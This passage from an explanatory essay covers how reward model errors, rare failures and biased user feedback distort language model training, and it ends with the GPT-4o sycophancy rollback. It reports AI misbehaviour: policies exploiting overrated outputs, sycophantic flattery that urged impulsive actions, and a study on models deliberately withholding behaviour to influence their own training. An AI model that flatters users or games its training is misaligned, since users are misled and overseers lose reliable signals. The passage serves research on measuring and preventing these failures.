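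They also prove that wrong scores for very improbable outputs barely affect training. This seems to contradict the worked example, where rare overrated outputs took over, but the proof covers a limited amount of training. Suppose the errors are at most two points, and the developer wants a policy within 1% of the one that correct scores would produce. In the simplest version of the theory, the mis-scored outputs must then start with a combined probability of no more than

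$$0.01 \times e^{-10T}$$

where $T$ is the training time in the theory's own units. At $T=1$ the limit is one in 2.2 million, and at $T=2$ it is one in 49 billion. The condition is stricter than necessary, so somewhat more common errors may be harmless too. But the longer a developer trains, the fewer rare errors this result covers.

Shang and colleagues used their analysis to modify the accuracy measure. The new version does not count a wrong ranking as an error if the worse output still scores below the policy's average. The measure can therefore miss an underrated good output if the test compares that output only with poor ones. To check the measure, they trained four language models against 13 reward models each and compared the test results with the gains in true reward. The modified measure usually predicted the gains better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlation stayed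 below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

Those tests used examples from the dataset the policies were trained on. Results on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark, were much less predictive. Shang and colleagues suggest that benchmarks often lack relevant prompts and outputs, so a developer should match both the test prompts and the outputs to the planned training. Even then, a correlation below 0.4 is a weak reason to choose a reward model, and a short trial of policy training may be more informative.

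### A more accurate judge that trained a worse policy

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied judges of creative writing that write their verdicts as text. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model to predict which of two stories had received more votes on Reddit. They then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for pairs of human-written stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing a story, and others gave only the answer.

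The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the answer-only judges at every size. The researchers then used each judge to choose between new stories from a policy during online DPO. In seven of eight matched comparisons, training with the answer-only judge produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold model. The average gap was 126 Elo points. On the usual Elo scale, the higher-rated side wins about 67% of pairwise contests at that gap.

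Comparing versions of the same judge is more direct because the format doesn't change. A reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% accurate after 300, but training with the earlier version produced the better policy.

Raychev and colleagues measured the judges' accuracy on human-written stories and then used them on a policy's stories, so the reversal fits the warning from Razin and colleagues about testing on outputs that didn't come from the policy. The reversal doesn't show that reasoning makes judges worse, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. The gold model may also have favoured the answer-only judges, since it too gives only answers. When a different model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two groups of policies, it chose the answer-only group's story 42 times, which is too close to half to show which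 group was better. Policies could also get high ratings without writing varied stories. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the answer-only group's best policy opened with the same line.

### What a clean sample rules out

These studies support testing a reward model on outputs from the policy it will train. However, such a test covers only what the policy writes now, which may differ from what it will write after training. The test can therefore make the reward model look better than it is, much as testing a credit scorecard only on accepted borrowers can.

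Suppose a tester reads $n$ independently sampled outputs and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of a clean sample is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest rate that would still give a clean sample 5% of the time, set

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a thousand samples contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about three per thousand. At that rate, a service that answers a million requests a day would have 3,000 failures a day.

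The bound applies only to the policy that generated the samples. The next table combines the bound with the tilt formula at $\beta = 4$ to show how common the failure could become if the reward model scores it one or two points above every other output.

| Clean samples before training | Highest failure rate before training | After training, if scored one point higher | After training, if scored two points higher |
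|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 63% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.6% | 47% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.16% | 8% |

Nearly half of the trained policy's outputs could be failures even if a developer read 10,000 outputs before training and found no failures.

The calculation also assumes that testers recognise every failure. If they miss half, the bound doubles to about $6/n$. If they miss all of them, as could happen when nobody checks the doses in fluent summaries, a clean sample provides no evidence about the failure rate.

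### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes three million clean samples, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), an early study of this problem in language models, tested several methods on three tiny models with one to four layers. Each method had to estimate how often a random input would make a chosen word fragment the model's top prediction. Wu and Hilton first ran 4.3 billion random inputs to find fragments with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method could then run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these events even once.

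One of their approaches was importance sampling. It draws cases from a distribution $q$ in which the event is common, then corrects for the difference from the original distribution $p$:

$$P_p(\text{event}) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim q}\left[\frac{p(z)}{q(z)}\,\mathbf{1}[z \text{ is an event}]\right]$$

The alternative, activation extrapolation, doesn't require finding any examples. One version records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and recombines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real cases into more than 4 billion artificial ones, but it assumes that the two parts are independent.

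Importance sampling gave the better estimates, and both approaches did better than ordinary sampling. However, importance sampling works only if it can find inputs that trigger the event. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash. No practical search could find an input with a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hashes as random.

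Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest events, while recombining activations tended to overestimate. Their method divides a rare event into stages and multiplies the chances of passing each one. For example, six stages with a 10% chance each give a probability of one in a million. This method usually did better than recombination when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because of its upward bias, which a developer worried about catastrophic failures might prefer.

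In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to whole answers rather than single word fragments. They first showed how much a test with one answer per prompt can miss. When Llama-3.1-8B always picked the most likely next fragment, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests. When it wrote 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

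To estimate such probabilities from fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely, then sampled answers from the altered model and reweighted them to match the original. Suppose that harmful answers make up one in 10,000 of the original model's answers and half of the altered model's, and that every harmful answer becomes more likely by the same factor. Out of 500 samples from the altered model, about 250 are harmful, and each has a weight of 0.0002. Harmless answers count as zero, so the average over all 500 is about 0.0001, the correct rate. A sample of 500 answers from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answers. In their experiments, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to get matching results.

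The weights stay small because the important cases are common in the sample, unlike the single summary with a weight of 5,000 in the earlier example.

The method requires access to the model's weights and a judge that can recognise harmful answers. The altered model must also produce every kind of harmful answer that the original produces. If one kind almost never appears in its samples, the estimate will usually leave it out, and the result will not show that it is missing.

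A policy trained on an uncorrected reward model could serve as the altered model. In the worked example, 63% of its outputs are bad and each bad output has a weight of 0.048, so multiplying the two recovers the original 3%. A developer could also put an estimated failure rate into the tilt formula to predict the effect of training. Angell and colleagues studied models that were no longer in training, so they did not test such predictions.

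### Forecasting from a smaller test

A model may behave well on nearly every prompt and badly on a few. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a test with a few hundred prompts to predict the worst result among tens of thousands. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it will show the behaviour in question. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that one prompt in $n$ reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics concerned with maxima, suggests that for large $n$

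$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

and Jones and colleagues estimate $C$ and $k$ from the ten highest probabilities in the test.

Suppose that one prompt in 100 has a probability of at least $10^{-6}$ of producing the behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least $10^{-4}$. The size of the exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the formula, it falls by another third with each further factor of ten, to 2.7 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst of 100,000 prompts should produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, far more often than the worst prompt in the test.

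Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models, with automatically written requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. In most of these experiments they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes only a single run of the model to calculate. When they used 900 requests to forecast the value for 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the test results instead of the ten highest.

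A model can give the same dangerous information in many different words, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment that sampled answers and checked them for a key term. Their forecasts of the probability that the worst request would produce the term were off by 0.17 on average, and correctly predicted whether it would exceed one half 75% of the time.

The forecasts depend on later prompts coming from the same distribution as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change how they ask, but results from Angell and colleagues suggest that wording could matter a lot. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request in 25 ordinary ways. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. A forecast also applies only to the model that answered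 the test prompts, and further training against a reward model changes that model.

A developer can partly address this problem by testing the trained model on realistic prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes past conversations with earlier models, has the new model write the next reply, and checks the replies for misbehaviour. The developer can publish the expected rates of misbehaviour before release and compare them with the rates users later encounter. The method accounts for changes in the policy, but the $3/n$ bound still limits what it can show about very rare failures.

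Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, reach rarer failures by working in stages, as Parulekar and Liu do, but without access to the model's internals. They tested 12 models for wasteful behaviour such as extremely long answers, and some estimates needed only 200 evaluations. Their prompts are strings of word fragments chosen by a mathematical rule, so the resulting probabilities are useful for comparing models under the same conditions but do not measure how often real users would see the failure.

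### Behaviour that training has suppressed

Behaviour can be rare because a model deliberately withholds it to influence its own training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) concludes that this is a possible failure of reinforcement learning with sufficiently capable language models. Deliberate withholding is not needed to explain the suppressed outputs in the worked example, which training made rare because they received low scores.

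To find out whether a newly trained reward model would still penalise the suppressed outputs, the developer has to give it some of them to score. A more precise estimate of the policy's failure rate can't show this. The easiest source of these outputs is a file of examples saved from earlier policies. Twenty saved summaries that omit a drug allergy, each paired with a corrected version, would quickly show whether the reward model still penalises the omission. At the worked example's rate of 0.06%, the trained policy would have to write about 35,000 summaries to produce twenty new ones with the omission.

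Saved examples also help when an earlier reward model underrated good outputs, if someone rates those outputs again. The methods for estimating rare events are less useful here, because the developer has to define the behaviour before searching for it. A developer who has never noticed that some summaries pointed out contradictions would not know to search for such summaries.

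## Feedback logged from deployed systems

A company whose assistant is already in use can collect labels without paying raters. Users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or copy an answer into a document, and the company logs these actions along with the prompts and answers. The prompts are ones that people really send, and there can be millions of them. But an answer gets a label only if the deployed policy writes it and the user then reacts to it. For an answer $y$ about which the user has opinion $o$, the chance that both happen is

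$$\pi(y \mid x)\;\times\;P(\text{user reacts} \mid x, y, o)$$

The company knows only the first factor. The second may depend on the very opinion it is trying to learn.

### How silent users can reverse a ranking

Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 users a plain, accurate answer and another 1,000 a flattering one. Users with strong feelings about an answer rate it 10% of the time, and those with mild feelings rate it 1% of the time.

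| | Plain answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied users | 900, mildly | 600, strongly |
| Dissatisfied users | 100, strongly | 400, mildly |
| Thumbs-up in the log | 9 | 60 |
| Thumbs-down in the log | 10 | 4 |
| Approval among all users | 90% | 60% |
| Approval among users who rated | 47% | 94% |

More people like the plain answer, but a reward model trained on this log would score the flattering one higher. The labels are missing not at random (MNAR), because among users who saw the plain answer, dissatisfied users were ten times as likely as satisfied ones to rate it. Without any assumption about the users who left no rating, the plain answer's true approval rate could be anywhere from 0.9% to 99%.

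### Weighting ratings by how often users give them

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CausalRM*, train reward models on clicks, copies and upvotes. They address this same problem, that people mostly give feedback on responses they feel strongly about. Their method estimates a propensity $\hat p$, the probability that a user gives feedback on a given response, and uses it to reweight the training data, much as lenders reweight accepted applicants. For $N$ logged answers, a standard loss of this kind is

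$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{rated}} \frac{\ell_i}{\hat p(x_i,y_i)}$$

This corrects for differences between kinds of answers, such as recipes that users rate often and poems that they rate rarely. It does not correct for differences between users who saw the same answer if the propensity depends only on the prompt and the answer. In the example, all 19 ratings of the plain answer would get the same weight, about 53, and its approval rate would stay at 47%. Giving ratings a weight of 100 from users with mild feelings and 10 from users with strong ones would recover the true rate of 90%, but a log of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings doesn't record how strongly each user felt.

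CausalRM also allows for ratings that differ from what the user really prefers. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, write out a loss that does this. Let $\mu$ be the probability that a good answer gets a negative rating and $\nu$ the probability that a bad answer gets a positive one. The loss for a positive rating is

$$\tilde\ell_{\text{up}} = \frac{(1-\nu)\,\ell_{\text{up}} - \mu\,\ell_{\text{down}}}{1-\mu-\nu}$$

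where $\ell_{\text{up}}$ and $\ell_{\text{down}}$ are the ordinary losses for the two ratings. The loss for a negative rating swaps "up" with "down" and $\mu$ with $\nu$. On average over the rating errors, the result equals the loss on correct labels, provided that $\mu$ and $\nu$ are right and add up to less than one.

A log generally can't provide those error rates. Suppose 72% of ratings for some kind of answer are positive, and users wrongly reject 10% of good answers ($\mu$ = 10%). The log fits equally well whether 70% of the answers are good and users wrongly approve 30% of the bad ones, or only 40% are good and users wrongly approve 60% of the bad ones.

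Pan and colleagues therefore use a small set of trusted labels to estimate error rates that can vary between answers. To test this, they kept 5% of the training labels clean and artificially corrupted the rest. They measured each reward model by $R^2$, the share of the variation in the true labels that its predictions explain. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset about harmful answers, $R^2$ rose from .652 with no correction to .803. The best competing method that used no clean labels reached .769, so most of the gain did not require clean labels.

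The CausalRM paper reports improvements of 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench, two safety tests, after policy training. Its reward-model results come from public datasets of explicit ratings, including PKU-SafeRLHF, so they are not evidence that the method can recover the opinions of users who leave no feedback in a real product.

### Learning from copied answers

Copying is harder to interpret than a thumbs-down, because a log of copies contains no negative labels. ImplicitRM, the method that Wang and colleagues developed for such signals, treats a copy as the product of two hidden variables:

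$$\text{copied} = \text{satisfied} \times \text{active}$$

Each variable is 0 or 1, and an active user is one who copies any satisfactory answer. One model estimates the probability $s$ that the user is satisfied, and another estimates the probability $t$ that the user is active. For an answer that nobody copied, the probability that the user was satisfied anyway is

$$\frac{s(1-t)}{1-st}$$

If a fraction $s = 0.8$ of answers satisfy users, and users copy a fraction $t = 0.25$ of those and none of the others, then they copy 20% of all answers, and 75% of the uncopied answers are satisfying. ImplicitRM would count each uncopied answer as 75% positive and 25% negative, retrain both models on these fractional labels, and repeat.

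Wang and colleagues prove that the resulting loss is unbiased if these probabilities are correct. The proof also assumes that every copy indicates satisfaction and that, for a given prompt and answer, activity is independent of satisfaction. People who copy only answers that delight them would violate the second assumption.

Even when both assumptions hold, the copy rate reveals only the product $st$. A rate of 20% fits $s = 0.8$ and $t = 0.25$, but it also fits $s = 0.25$ and $t = 0.8$. The update can't choose between them, because the average of the fractional labels is

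$$st + (1-st)\,\frac{s(1-t)}{1-st} = s$$

which returns whatever value of $s$ the model started with. Any separation of satisfaction from activity must therefore come from the way the two models generalise across answers, or from outside information such as a survey.

The experiments used three public datasets with known labels and simulated the copying. The table gives $R^2$ on the true labels.

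| Dataset | Silence counted as dissatisfaction | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | .118 | .279 | .311 |
| UltraFeedback | .146 | .475 | .521 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | .554 | .754 | .787 |

Policies trained with the ImplicitRM reward models were also safer. A 7-billion-parameter policy scored .926 on HarmBench, compared with .838 when silence counted as dissatisfaction. Another language model judged the answers.

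Most of the gain in the table comes from not treating silence as dissatisfaction, and several older methods don't treat it that way either. The simulation was also simpler than the problem that motivated the method. Wang and colleagues point out that people copy factual answers but rarely copy casual conversation, however much they enjoy it. In their simulation, the chance that a user acted depended on whether the answer was good, not on its type.

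CausalRM and ImplicitRM both try to correct for users' selection of which answers get feedback, but not for the policy's selection of which answers to produce. ImplicitRM's target is users' average satisfaction with the answers in the log, so it leaves out any answer the deployed policy never wrote. CausalRM's weights likewise apply only to answers that users could have rated.

### Random assignment and replay

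A company may also want to use its log to compare models, but this is difficult when users choose the model themselves. Suppose half of all users like short answers and the other half like detailed ones.

| | Concise model | Detailed model |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating from users who like short answers | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Average rating from users who like detail | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Average over all users | 0.6 | 0.7 |
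| Average in the log, if users pick the model they prefer | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The concise model is rated higher in the log, although the detailed one would be better for the population as a whole. The comparison is confounded because users' tastes affect both the choice of model and the rating.

Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, show how to recover the true averages without the log. The company first assigns models to a small group of users at random and records their ratings. This gives $r^*(x,y)$, the average rating of output $y$ for prompt $x$ by users who did not choose the model. The company then replays stored prompts through each candidate model $a$ and averages over the outputs:

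$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim a(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r^*(x,y)\big]$$

The result $q(x,a)$ is how well model $a$ would do on prompt $x$ if everyone who sent $x$ used $a$. The log can then make the estimate of $r^*$ more precise, but the comparison is valid without it.

This requires the replay to reproduce what users would see. A user's tastes may affect the output only through the stored prompt, which rules out long conversations that adapt to the user. Ratings must also mean the same thing during and after the experiment, and the experiment must be able to produce every output that the replay generates.

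Jin and Syrgkanis tested several ways to use the log, using summaries that 20 systems wrote of 48 news articles. A language model had scored the summaries, and the researchers simulated the users' choices and the random assignment. They measured regret, here the average loss in score from recommending the wrong system for an article.

| Logged ratings | Randomised ratings | Regret, randomised ratings only | Regret, best method using the log |
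|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | .0170 | .0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | .0121 | .0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | .0140 | .0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | .0118 | .0120 |

The log helped with 20 randomised ratings but added nothing with 200. A method that used only the log also did well, with a regret of .0128 for the smaller log, so confounding did little harm in this test. A company couldn't know that in advance without some randomised ratings. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also recommend targeted interventions because of the limits of observational data.

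Assigning models at random serves the same purpose as a lender's random approvals. Monedo made 1,967 loans at random, so its judgement of those applicants didn't determine whether the outcome was observed. Random assignment of models sacrifices much less, since the user still gets an answer. The company can also replay past requests, whereas a lender can't rerun last year's applications to see who would have repaid.

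Random approvals have wider coverage, though, because they can include any applicant, even one the lender would always refuse, while random assignment covers only what the participating models write. The experiment must also get a rating from everyone it assigns. If participants can ignore the thumbs buttons, they still select which outputs get labels, and the ratings can be missing not at random (MNAR) despite the random assignment.

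### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on April 28 because the model had become too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

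The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that these changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the user ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers, but it published no experiment that isolated the ratings' effect.

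Before the release, the standard test results generally looked good. In a trial, a small share of users could rate answers and compare them side by side, and they seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the users' response and later called this the wrong decision.

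Some of this fits the pattern of missing labels. Most chatbot users never use the thumbs buttons, and those who do may differ from the rest, as in the example of the plain and flattering answers. OpenAI did not publish figures on who rated responses, so nobody outside the company can tell how much this mattered. The ratings also came too early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

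However, the main problem seems to be that the labels rewarded the wrong thing. Users saw the new model's answers in the trial and approved of them. Getting a rating from every user would not have helped if most people like to hear that they are right. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) cites earlier findings that people prefer responses that agree with them and judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that if raters favour agreement, the learned reward will too, even with unlimited data and a reward model that can fit the data perfectly.

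The trial could not expose this error because it relied partly on the same kind of thumbs ratings that had trained the model. Exposing it required a different measurement, such as expert ratings of how the model responds to a user who is mistaken. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because he doubted anyone understood all the ways it could go wrong.

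OpenAI noticed the error quickly once the model was in wide use. By the Sunday after the release, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had convinced the company that something was wrong. This fits the earlier argument that overrated behaviour gets noticed because it becomes common.

### Answers that no deployed policy writes

Even if doctors rated every summary in a log of ten million, the log would contain no ratings of the kinds of summary the deployed policy never writes, such as those that point out contradictions in the notes. A new model could write some of these summaries from the stored notes, but nobody would have rated them yet.

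Logs from older or competing models can help if those models pointed out contradictions. Written comments can also help. A doctor might complain that the assistant missed a conflict between two doses. This gives the developer a reason to write a summary that points out the conflict and ask doctors what they think of it, since the complaint alone doesn't show how they would rate it.
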